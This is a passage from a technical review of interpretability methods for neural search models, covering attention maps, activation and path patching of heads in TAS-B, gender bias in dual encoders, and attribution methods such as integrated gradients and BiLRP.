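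| Measure of importance | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

If the most heavily weighted input were equally likely to help or hurt, the rate would be 50%, so attention does somewhat better than chance. The tests used recurrent or convolutional models for text, and transformers (VisualBERT and LXMERT) only for questions about images. Measures that worked well on the simpler models often did worse on the transformers. Adding layers to the text models also tended to increase violations, so they may be more common in a 12-layer encoder.

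The sign of a word's effect matters for retrievers too, since "snowfall" might raise a document's score for "average snowfall nyc" and lower it for "average rainfall nyc".

### Do the maps help users?

In 2025, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study (*User Perception of Attention Visualizations*). A transformer called XLNet suggested a label, and the display highlighted words according to the model's last-layer attention, averaged over all heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6 for the highlighted words and were above 4 for the model's predicted probability.

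The visual style affected the ratings. For systematic reviews, background-colour highlights scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, even though bars show the values more precisely. People may therefore find one attention map more helpful than another for reasons unrelated to the model.

Akula and Zhu (2022) ran a larger study with 180 participants in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They showed people predictions from a bird image classifier, with one of eight kinds of explanation or none. They measured trust by how well participants could tell which images the model would get right and which wrong, and combined the two scores into a measure of reliance. Heatmaps of important image regions did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with no explanation. Some explanations that used concepts, such as stripes, or showed what would have changed the prediction did improve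 both. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

Despite the study's title, none of these heatmaps showed attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, and the five methods included gradient-based and other attribution methods of the kind Bastings and Filippova recommend over attention. The study therefore provides evidence that heatmaps in general may not help people predict a model's behaviour, but little evidence about attention maps of text.

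### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that attention weights correlate only weakly with other importance measures in recurrent classifiers, and that models with different attention can make nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should worry anyone who wants attention to give one true, faithful account. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not the ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that attention is one possible explanation, but also tests it by deleting the most heavily weighted sentences of legal cases to see whether the predictions change.

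Researchers differ over what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want it to identify the words responsible for the output, and if several sets of words would each be enough to produce that output, they think the model should highlight them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this standard for faithful explanations, but note that some researchers use "explanation" for any plausible account of a decision. Under that definition, the existence of other heatmaps doesn't count against attention as an explanation, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the account plausible. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

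Researchers also disagree about whether changing a trained model's attention weights is a fair test. According to *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), it puts the model in a state that no training would have produced, because the attention weights and the other parameters developed together. This concern is reasonable for extreme changes, such as moving nearly all the attention to "was", but moderate changes seem less of a problem. For instance, the retriever bge-m3 still worked well after Michail and colleagues evened out its last [CLS] row without retraining it.

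## What happens when a retriever's attention heads are replaced or switched off?

Replacing or switching off a few attention heads can change a retriever's score substantially. In TAS-B, the best-studied case, the attention maps of two of the influential heads show no link between matching words, so someone reading the maps would probably have ignored those heads. The results also depend on the test. Heads that raise the score when researchers add a query word at the end of a document have no effect, or lower the score, when they add it at the beginning.

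### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from a run on one text into a run on a slightly different text. Chen and colleagues adapted it to retrieval in the 2024 study that supplied the snowfall example. They make two versions of the document, one with an extra query word at the end and one with a filler word in the same place:

```
[CLS] the average snowfall is 75 cm per year in nyc . snowfall [SEP]
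[CLS] the average snowfall is 75 cm per year in nyc . a [SEP]
```

The filler gives both versions 14 tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The word "a" should hardly affect the score.

TAS-B first encodes the "snowfall" version, and the program saves the output of every head. TAS-B then encodes the "a" version, and the program records the score. In a third run, TAS-B encodes the "a" version again, but the program replaces the output of one head, such as 0.9, with that head's saved output from the "snowfall" run. The later layers use the saved output to compute a new [CLS] vector, which gives a new score. The query vector stays the same throughout.

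Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, give the formula for the effect of a patch. With $s_{\text{extra}}$ for the "snowfall" version and $s_{\text{filler}}$ for the "a" version, it is

$$\text{impact} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{extra}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

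Suppose the "a" version scores 100, the "snowfall" version 102 and the patched run 101.2. The impact is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6, so this head's output alone produces 60% of the rise. An impact of 0 means the patch did not change the score.

A claim about mechanism needs this kind of evidence. Researchers can patch other parts of the network the same way, such as the residual stream at one token in one layer, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 possible patches for this document.

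The direction of copying also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying from the "snowfall" run into the "a" run tests whether a head's output is enough to raise the score. Copying the other way tests whether the rise depends on that head. If two heads do the same job, either may be enough to raise the score without being necessary.

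### Ablation and path patching

Ablation switches a head off, while patching replaces its output with the output from a different text. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with an average over many texts. Mean ablation usually disrupts later layers less, since they may never receive an output of zero in normal use. Both methods remove everything the head does, including work unrelated to the extra "snowfall". The online version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

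Activation patching does not show the route by which a head affects the score. Head 2.3 might use the output of head 0.9, or that output might reach the last layer almost unchanged. Path patching separates these routes, and Lu and colleagues used it to trace matches through a cross-encoder. To test the route from 0.9 to 2.3, the program patches 0.9 in a third run and saves the resulting output of 2.3. In a fourth run, it leaves 0.9 alone and inserts only that saved output. Any change in the score must have come from 0.9 through 2.3.

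### Four heads in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues asked whether TAS-B follows TFC1, a rule under which, if two documents are equally long, the one containing a query word more often should score higher. They took about 6,800 queries from the MS MARCO development set, retrieved 100 passages for each, and altered the passages as above. They kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most on average, because an extra "the" would barely change the score and leave nothing to trace. Their results therefore describe queries for which an extra word has an unusually large effect.

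They began with the residual stream. In the early layers, the effect of the extra word appeared at that word and at copies of it already in the passage. In layers 4 and 5, the last two, the effect moved to [CLS]. A [CLS]-pooled retriever requires this shift, which resembles the late transfer to [CLS] in cross-encoders.

Patching the outputs of whole attention or feed-forward layers showed no clear effect, so the researchers turned to single heads. Heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out. Patching them recovered the whole rise in the score and sometimes more. Impacts can therefore add up to well over 1 and are not shares of a total. Zero ablation and mean ablation of these heads each caused significant losses, which supports the patching result.

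The four heads had a strong effect in the top tenth of each query's passages and almost none in the bottom tenth. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. But no head in a dual encoder can detect relevance to the query. Perhaps the best passages more often contain the added word already, which would activate heads that respond to repeated words.

The researchers also tried the reverse test, replacing every occurrence of a query word with a filler, and found no important heads. They thought this might be because the heads only amplify. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found a simpler reason, which is that only 1,029 documents, about 10% of the total, originally contained the word. In the other pairs, the original and altered texts were identical, so there was no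 difference in score to recover. This test is therefore no evidence for or against the four heads.

### What the maps of these heads show

After patching, Chen and colleagues measured which tokens the added word attends to in each head. They also patched one type of token at a time to find where in the document each head has its effect. In the table, "earlier copies" are occurrences of the added word that were already in the document.

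| Head | Main attention from the added word | Effect of patching one type of token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | earlier copies | score rises at the added word |
| 1.6 | earlier copies, sometimes [SEP] | score rises at earlier copies |
| 2.3 | [SEP] | score falls at earlier copies |
| 3.8 | not earlier copies | score rises at [CLS] and earlier copies |

Chen and colleagues describe head 1.6 inconsistently. They say it attends mainly to earlier copies of the word, but also list it with 2.3 among the heads whose attention moves to [SEP]. Their later discussion groups it with 0.9, and van Marken and Petcu likewise found that both heads attend mainly to copies of the word. Both descriptions of 1.6 could be right, because the 2024 study looked separately at documents with and without an earlier copy, and a head that usually attends to copies may attend to [SEP] when there are none.

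For heads 0.9 and 1.6, the attention maps are consistent with the patching results. A map of head 0.9 would show a line from the second "snowfall" to the first, and patching shows that the head affects the score.

Head 2.3 shows why it is risky to rely on attention maps. Heavy attention to [SEP] often means that a head is doing almost nothing, yet patching 2.3 changed the score strongly. This may be because the researchers measured attention only from the added word, while the patch replaced the head's output for all 14 tokens. The head's important effect may be on the other tokens. By layer 2, the vector of [SEP] may also contain information about the rest of the text. Van Marken and Petcu describe the head's attention inconsistently, as going to [CLS] in one place and to separator tokens in another. The head doesn't link repeated words in either description.

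Chen and colleagues suggest that the early heads detect repeated words and write the result into the residual stream, where the middle heads use it to build a more general relevance signal. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing it would require path patching from heads 0.9 and 1.6 to heads 2.3 and 3.8, which they recommend as future work.

### Two attempts to reproduce the result

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original data and found the same four heads when they added the word at the end of the document. When they put it at the beginning, a test the 2024 study had not reported for single heads, the impacts of all heads were close to zero, and three of the original four had the lowest values. The added word still had an effect at the beginning, and the impact at its token was stronger than when it came last.

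The researchers also ran TAS-B on Spanish and Chinese translations of MS MARCO. The results by token type resembled the English ones, with the effect starting at the added word and moving to [CLS]. But no single head had a large impact in either language, wherever the word was added. TAS-B was trained on English text, and the researchers suggest it may have no clear attention patterns for other languages.

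They also tested the effect of document length by doubling each document with copies of "guantanamo", a word that appeared in no query or document, and comparing this with adding padding. Only the [CLS] position in later layers had an effect. Almost every head had a slight positive impact when the added words came at the end, so again no small group of heads was responsible.

Van Marken and Petcu found an error in the original code, which put the filler in a different place from the one the 2024 study described. Patching copies outputs between matching positions, so a filler at the start of the document, for example, would put every following token one place out of line. With the filler in the right place, more of the effect came from the added word and less from earlier copies. Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 remained important, but 3.8 did not. Savolainen and colleagues used the original data, so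 their agreement on 3.8 may only reflect the same error.

When the added word came at the beginning, van Marken and Petcu found that the same three heads had a negative impact. The two reproductions differ on the size of this effect, but neither found that the heads raise the score in this case.

### Do these heads count words?

The evidence supports the claim that three heads in TAS-B help a repeated word at the end of an English document to raise the score, at least for queries where the repetition has a large effect. This claim concerns repeated words in general, not matches with the query. The heads do not seem to count occurrences of a word such as "snowfall", because a head that did so should respond to an extra occurrence anywhere in the document, and these do not.

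Counting also requires responding to more than one extra copy. Van Marken and Petcu appended the same word $K$ times and then $K+1$ times, for $K$ from 1 to 10. They looked for heads whose effect on the score shrinks with each further copy, as in BM25. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 still mostly raised the score, while heads 1.0 and 1.9 strongly lowered it. Up to $K = 5$, the average size of each pair's impact closely followed a logarithmic curve, with $R^2$ values of 0.92 for the first pair and 0.98 for the second ($R^2$ is 1 for a perfect fit).

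The researchers take these curves as evidence that the heads follow the rule of diminishing credit. The evidence is weak, because each curve fits two parameters to about five points. The impact formula also divides by the gain from the extra copy, which shrinks as $K$ grows, and this shrinking denominator could explain part of the increase.

TAS-B does not always follow the basic rule either. One more copy lowered the score in about 8% of the pairs, and in 39% at $K = 10$. Van Marken and Petcu removed these pairs before patching. A passage that ends in ten copies of "snowfall" is unlike anything in the training data, so the higher figure may not generalise well to ordinary documents.

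*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package for patching retrievers and demonstrates it on less selective data: 1,000 query-passage pairs from two years of the TREC Deep Learning track. The researchers added either a random query word or the one with the highest IDF. In the dual encoder, no single head responded strongly, and different heads in the later layers responded to the two kinds of word. In the cross-encoder, several heads responded consistently. The researchers find this difference unsurprising because the dual encoder encodes query and document separately. The dual-encoder result differs from the finding of four heads in TAS-B, which may be mainly because the TAS-B experiment used the 100 most sensitive queries.

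MechIR loads dual encoders and cross-encoders in a form that exposes their internal outputs, builds the pairs of texts, patches layers or single heads, and plots the effects and the attention patterns. The first release did not include path patching, though its developers planned to add it.

### Gender in five dual encoders

In the 2026 study of gender bias, Chen and colleagues extended MechIR with path patching. A search for "career opportunities nurse", for example, should not rank a page higher because it addresses men instead of women. They used Grep-BiasIR, a dataset of 118 gender-neutral queries, each with one relevant and one non-relevant document. Each document has a female, a male and a neutral version, which makes 708 documents in total. The versions differ only in words such as "women", "men" and "you".

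Patching requires texts of equal length, so the researchers had to edit some documents. For example, the tokenizer splits "moms" into two pieces but keeps "parents" whole, so they replaced "moms" with "mothers".

The study covered three [CLS]-pooled retrievers (TAS-B, another DistilBERT and a MiniLM) and two mean-pooled ones (a DistilBERT and a BERT). In all five, gendered versions of a document tended to score lower than neutral ones, and male versions tended to score higher than female ones. Many documents, however, scored about the same in every version.

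Activation patching first located the difference in the starting vectors of the gendered words, which the design more or less guarantees because the two texts differ only in those words. The later layers are more informative: the effect moved from the gendered words to [CLS] in the [CLS]-pooled DistilBERT but stayed at the gendered words in the mean-pooled DistilBERT.

Path patching then identified the heads that pass the difference on to the final vectors. In the DistilBERT models these were 4.1, 4.5, 4.10, 5.3 and 5.11, with the strongest effects in the last layer. In MiniLM the effect was spread over more heads. In the 12-layer BERT, the main heads in the last layer were 11.3 and 11.11, the same positions within the layer as 5.3 and 5.11. DistilBERT inherited its starting weights from BERT, which may explain the similarity and means that the results from the five models are not all independent.

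None of these heads is among the four from the earlier TAS-B study, which found no important heads in the last two layers. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies altered different words and used different patching methods. Path patching to the final vectors finds heads that affect those vectors without going through later heads, so most of them are in late layers. Activation patching also measures any effect an early head has through later heads.

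To confirm the result, the researchers replaced the outputs of the identified heads with their averages. The score differences shrank in all three comparisons, most of all between male and female versions. But in comparisons with neutral versions, the largest differences did not shrink. In many of these pairs, the neutral word was also in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". When the researchers excluded such documents, replacing the outputs had a more even effect.

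They conclude that the heads carry information about both gender and matching words, but the ablation result alone does not show this. If the heads carried the match on "partner", switching them off should have reduced that gap as well. The result is at least as consistent with the match affecting the score in some other way.

The researchers first found the heads and only then examined their attention, from [CLS] or, under mean pooling, from the gendered words. Attention to [SEP] was high but fell in the last layer. Words that also occurred in the query received more attention in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones, which the researchers count as further evidence of matching. However, the heads have no access to the query. A more likely explanation is that they attend to words central to a document's topic, which are more often query words if the document is relevant.

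Choosing the heads by their effect on the score, before looking at any maps, largely avoids the selection problem.

They also tried to correct the bias by changing the heads' outputs. For each pair of versions, they calculated the average difference in the outputs of the last-layer heads, multiplied it by a number between −5 and 5, and added it as the model ran. In the mean-pooled DistilBERT, this moved the scores towards female versions at one end of the range and towards male versions at the other. Adding a similar difference to the starting vectors of the gendered words reduced the gap in either direction, possibly because it acted as noise. The researchers warn that changing the heads could also affect word matching, and they tested it on only 100 documents.

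### Problems with measuring the effect

The impact formula from the TAS-B experiments becomes unreliable when the two texts have nearly the same score, because it then divides by almost zero. Polyakov, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Towards Best Practices of Axiomatic Activation Patching in Information Retrieval*, introduced an alternative that the gender study uses:

$$PE = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

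Here $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the scores of the two versions, and the program patches the lower-scoring one. The denominator is always at least 1. The invented numbers below show the difference for two pairs of documents.

| Difference between versions | Change from the patch | Original formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 0.05 |

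With the original formula, the two pairs average 1.50, which would mean the head accounts for more than the whole effect. Nearly all of that average comes from a pair with almost no difference to account for. With the new formula, the average is 0.25.

The new formula has drawbacks too. A patch that fully recovers a difference gets 0.89 if the difference is 2 but only 0.45 if it is 0.5. The values also depend on the scale of the scores. In a retriever whose scores lie between −1 and 1, the result is close to the plain change in score, so researchers cannot compare it directly with results from a model whose scores are around 100.

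*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the small denominator differently, by measuring how often the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one, where chance is 0.5. This measure suits retrieval because users see the order of documents and not their scores, but it misses any change too small to swap two documents.

Savolainen and colleagues point out that the original formula also wrongly assumes that the extra word always raises the score. Suppose that "snowfall" lowers the score by 1 and the patch lowers it by 0.6. The impact is −0.6 / −1 = 0.6, the same as for a head that raised the score. An average over many documents can therefore mix opposite effects. The gender study avoided this by first sorting each pair into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring version.

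The choice of altered text also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results for text-generating models can change with how researchers alter the input and measure the output. A lone "snowfall" after the full stop is not natural English. Chen and colleagues saw no significant difference when they inserted words in more natural contexts, but they checked this only informally.

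Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that work together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine such hidden interactions in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. If the score rose only when heads 0.9 and 1.6 both responded to the second "snowfall", patching either one alone would have no effect, and a ranking of single heads would leave out both.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, patching unrelated parts should have no effect, and the result should hold for new examples. The TAS-B heads meet the first two conditions for words at the end of English documents, but fail the last one when the word is at the beginning instead.

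## Which other methods explain a match, and how can a map be checked?

Attribution methods explain a match more directly than attention maps because they start from the score and divide it among words or pairs of words. Other methods examine what information a text vector contains, or how well traditional search statistics can reproduce a ranking. Each method has weaknesses, and researchers have tried only some of these methods on retrievers. An attention map can still suggest what to look for, but the user has to check that suggestion against the score.

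### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline $r$ to the real input $x$. The share of input number $i$ in the output $f$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(r + \alpha(x - r))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The shares add up exactly to $f(x) - f(r)$. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at, say, 50 points, then adds up the 768 shares of each token's vector.

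A retriever has two inputs, so Yüksel and Kamps (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, apply the method to one text at a time. For the document, they keep the query unchanged and create a baseline by replacing every document token with the padding token [PAD]. They then do the same for the query. Suppose the snowfall document scores 100 for its query and the padded document scores 70. The attributions for the document's tokens then add up to 30. A different query would give different attributions.

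One study compared a mean-pooled DistilBERT retriever trained on MS MARCO with two versions adapted to new subjects by training on artificial queries. Adaptation raised nDCG@10 from 0.267 to 0.368 on financial questions and from 0.651 to 0.716 on COVID-19 research. For a question about investing in gold, the original model's most important words across the top 25 documents included "is" and "french", while the adapted model's included "hedge" and "gold". In the COVID-19 collection, the titles of relevant papers lowered the score in the original model and raised it in the adapted one. This change makes sense because the documents used for adaptation began with their titles, while those in MS MARCO do not.

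The word lists come from one random query per collection, and the researchers did not test whether deleting the highlighted words changed the ranking. They also report that [CLS] and [SEP] receive no attribution, but this is weak evidence about what those tokens do in the model. If a token is the same in the baseline and the real text, $x_i - r_i$ is zero, so its attribution is zero whatever its role.

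*Visual Explanation for Open-domain Question Answering with BERT* (Shao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes VEQA, a visual tool that also uses integrated gradients. VEQA covers DPR and the model that extracts answers from the passages DPR finds. Its developers decided against attention heatmaps because several long passages per question would clutter the display. For integrated gradients, the tool uses [MASK] tokens as the baseline. It also attributes the output to individual attention weights, so a large weight counts only if the output is sensitive to it. It then draws the strongest links as a tree.

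One expert who used VEQA to explore DPR concluded that DPR relied on the passage's title and on words shared by the question and the passage. In one failed search, "dragon" and "super" were prominent while "episode" and "113" were not, which might explain the failure. This expert co-authored the study, so the conclusion needs independent testing. VEQA's trees depend on a threshold that the user sets, and sometimes leave out words that integrated gradients marks as important.

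### Why a match calls for pairs of words

Integrated gradients can show that "snowfall" in the document raises the score, but not which query word is responsible for that effect. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) treats the method as inapplicable to dual encoders because their scores arise from interactions between the two inputs. This is too strict if the query stays fixed, because the score is then an ordinary function of the document and the method can be applied. Even then, attributing the score to single words hides the interactions.

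Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from an encoder that only multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. The dot product of two encoded inputs is then

$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_i, W_{i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

where $W_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix. Every term contains one feature from each input, so none of them belongs to a single word.

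Suppose an encoder just adds up word vectors, and the score is the dot product of the query and document sums. The query contains "snowfall" (2, 0) and "nyc" (0, 1), and the document contains "snowfall" (2, 0) and "oslo" (0, −1). The score is 3, with 4 from the two copies of "snowfall", −1 from "nyc" and "oslo", and 0 from the other two pairs. "Oslo" lowers the score only because the query contains "nyc".

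BERT is not linear, so its score does not split up this neatly. The equivalent is a second derivative, which measures how a document word's effect on the score changes with a query word.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to pairs of words. A Siamese encoder is a dual encoder $e$ that uses the same network for both texts. The method starts by isolating the part of the score that depends on both texts, $a$ and $b$, using reference texts $r_a$ and $r_b$ made of padding tokens:

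$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Suppose the real query and document score 100 together. The document scores 60 with a padded query, the query scores 50 with a padded document, and the two padded texts score 40. The interaction is then 100 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 30.

This quantity equals the second derivative of the score, integrated along the paths from both reference texts to the real ones. Since neither text affects the other's encoding, the double integral splits into two separate parts. Each is an "integrated Jacobian", which records how output number $k$ responds to input number $i$ on average along the path:

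$$(J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a))}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Multiplying the two Jacobians gives the contribution of each pair of input numbers:

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\, (J_a^\top J_b)_{ij}\, (b - r_b)_j$$

Adding up these contributions for each pair of tokens produces a table with one number per pair, or 5 × 13 = 65 numbers for the snowfall texts. Unlike an attention map, the table pairs query words with document words, and its numbers can be negative. It looks like ColBERT's similarity table, but a dual encoder never computes these numbers to obtain its score.

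In the example, the table adds up to 30 rather than 100. To make it add up to the whole score, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference text's vector from every text vector and use a dot product instead of cosine similarity. The model then needs fine-tuning to work with these changes. The best adjusted model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.859 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.876 for its unadjusted version. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the table explains the adjusted model's scores, not the original's.

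In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), Möller and colleagues extended the method to models that, like DPR, have two different encoders. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), an approximate version works on unmodified models, and its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. Users of an unmodified retriever should still report the parts of the score that the table leaves out, because a document might rank highly partly by scoring well with any query, even a padded one.

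In the 2023 study, one table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the strongest 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Reproducing the score with a standard deviation below 5% required at least 78% of the token pairs. A picture of only the strongest links can therefore be misleading, even if the full table is exact.

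The calculation can also be slow. For the best model, 50 steps along the path were enough to attribute the score to the vectors at layer 9, with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and the results for earlier layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. Attributing the score to a late layer takes less computation, but a vector there already contains information from other words. The experiments also used pairs of sentences rather than queries and passages.

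### BiLRP

Eberle and colleagues' own method, BiLRP, also produces a table of pairs, but without a path from a baseline. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output value backwards through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each input contributed. BiLRP does this for every number $m$ in the two text vectors, then multiplies and adds the results:

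$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m \text{LRP}_m(x)_i \cdot \text{LRP}_m(x')_{i'}$$

Replacing LRP with the gradient multiplied by the input gives a simpler method, Hessian × Product, but gradients become noisy in deep networks.

Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP on image models. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted it to BERT in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, so only pairs of identical nouns should matter. They then compared each method's table of token-pair scores with the correct table. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. Comparing the final token vectors directly scored 0.67, because it linked identical words whether or not they were nouns. A ColBERT-style similarity table for a dual encoder could therefore overstate the importance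 of repeated words.

The researchers also examined models that score sentence similarity. In mean-pooled BERT without fine-tuning, the largest positive contribution came from matching one sentence's [SEP] token with the other's. This contribution was much smaller in a fine-tuned Sentence-BERT model, where pairs of nouns contributed most. So even if attention to [SEP] does little inside the network, the final [SEP] vector can affect a mean-pooled score.

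BiLRP treats attention weights as fixed when it works backwards, so it misses any effect a word has by changing those weights. It also cannot assign the network's learned constants to any pair of words, so the table does not add up exactly to the score. Explaining one pair of texts took about two minutes on an older graphics card. Even if the program reuses the query's half of the calculation, explaining 100 documents would take over an hour and a half.

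### Reading a vector as a list of words

A text vector can also be turned into a list of words. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) passed DPR's query and passage vectors through the part of BERT that predicts masked words. For a vector $h$, this part gives each vocabulary word $w$ the probability

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(v_w \cdot g(h))}{\sum_u \exp(v_u \cdot g(h))}$$

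where $v_w$ is the word's starting vector and $g$ is a small learned function. DPR's fine-tuning never used this part of BERT, yet the words it produced made sense. For "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the highest-ranked words included "justices" and "nine", the answer.

In DPR, 63% of the words shared by a question and its correct passage were among the top 20 for the question vector, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage vector. In BERT before fine-tuning, the figures were 16% and 8%. Exact word matches are therefore prominent in DPR's vectors.

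The passage encoder also seems to predict which words people will ask about. In the ranked word lists for passages, one divided by a word's rank averaged 0.26 for words that also appeared in the question and 0.03 for passage words in general. Some passage vectors seem to lose important words, which Ram and colleagues call "token amnesia". In one failed search, "michael" ranked low for a passage with that name in its title. Adding word information to the vectors raised another retriever's average score on BEIR from 43.1 to 44.1, which suggests that the missing words matter.

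The word list is still only a partial view of the vector. BERT learned to predict one masked word from that word's own vector, not to describe a whole passage. A high rank also does not show that the word raised the score for a particular query.

### Removing information from the vectors

Information can be present in a retriever without affecting its results. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024), in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, tested for this in TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer retriever that, despite its name, represents each text as a single vector. They first trained small models, called probes, to predict six properties from the vectors at each layer. They then removed each property and measured how much retrieval performance fell.

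For a numerical property such as the BM25 score, let the rows of $X$ be the vectors and let $y$ hold the property's values. The direction $u = X^\top y$ is the one along which the vectors vary with the property, and this matrix removes it:

$$P = I - \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}$$

The researchers multiplied the vectors at one layer by $P$ and ran the later layers as usual. For categories such as question type, they used an iterative method that can remove several directions. As a control, they removed random directions and checked that the probes could still detect the property.

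Removing information about BM25 scores or term importance hurt retrieval most at layers 9 and 10, counting from 1. Question type mattered most around layers 10 and 11, and names of people, places and other entities mattered at almost every layer. Removing most of these properties from the last layer had little effect, perhaps because the model had already used the information or stored it in another form.

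Removing semantic similarity or coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) had no substantial effect. TCT-ColBERT may still use meaning, because the method removes only information that a linear model can read, and the retriever could use the same information in another form. The semantic similarity labels also came from another neural model, which may measure similarity differently from TCT-ColBERT.

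### Sparse autoencoders

Probing requires researchers to choose the properties in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features, or "latents", from the vectors themselves. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained one on vectors for 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries from the dual encoder SimLM. The autoencoder converts each vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is almost entirely zeros, then tries to rebuild the vector:

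$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps only the largest values, an average of $k$ per text. The researchers then had a language model describe each latent from the passages that activated it most. For example, a query with "womb" and a passage with "uterus" both activated a latent described as uterine anatomy and health.

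Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off. The table compares retrieval results using the rebuilt vectors with results on a test in which a language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a latent.

| Active latents per text | MRR@10 on MS MARCO | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM vectors | 0.411 | – |
| 128 | 0.371 | 76.4% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
| 32 | 0.328 | 85.9% |

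The latents that are easiest to interpret therefore leave out information that accounts for a fifth of SimLM's MRR@10. An explanation based on them could miss the detail that made SimLM rank one document above another.

Human annotators who saw a query, two passages and descriptions of their latents correctly guessed which passage SimLM ranked higher in 90% to 94% of cases. They may often have guessed correctly by judging which passage was more relevant, and the main results do not include annotators who saw only the texts. Park and colleagues warn that the latents are probably incomplete and dependent on the training data.

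### Imitating ColBERT with classical features

In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict ColBERTv2's behaviour without looking inside the model. They used 26 traditional features, including BM25, the share of query words in the passage and the position of the first match. Their data came from 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each.

The features explained only about 28% of the variation in ColBERT's scores ($R^2 = 0.28$), but a separate model trained to reproduce ColBERT's ranking reached an nDCG@5 of 0.99. The researchers conclude that traditional features largely account for ColBERT's ranking, while its neural part mainly affects the size of the scores. The score predictions relied heavily on the query's length and average IDF, which are the same for every passage and so cannot affect the ranking.

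The nDCG@5 of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only five passages the metric covers the whole list. Sukherman and colleagues compare it with 0.59 for a random order, but the 0.59 assumes one relevant passage per query, whereas they were measuring agreement with ColBERT's scores. If those scores served as grades of relevance, a random order could also score highly. With invented scores of 20, 18, 17, 16 and 15, a random order would average 0.96 and the reverse order would get 0.93.

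Their Kendall's τ of 0.38 means that the imitation put about 69% of passage pairs in the same order as ColBERT, compared with 50% for a random order. The researchers also point out that MS MARCO favours word matching and that similar output does not show that ColBERT computes these features internally.

### Checking an attention map

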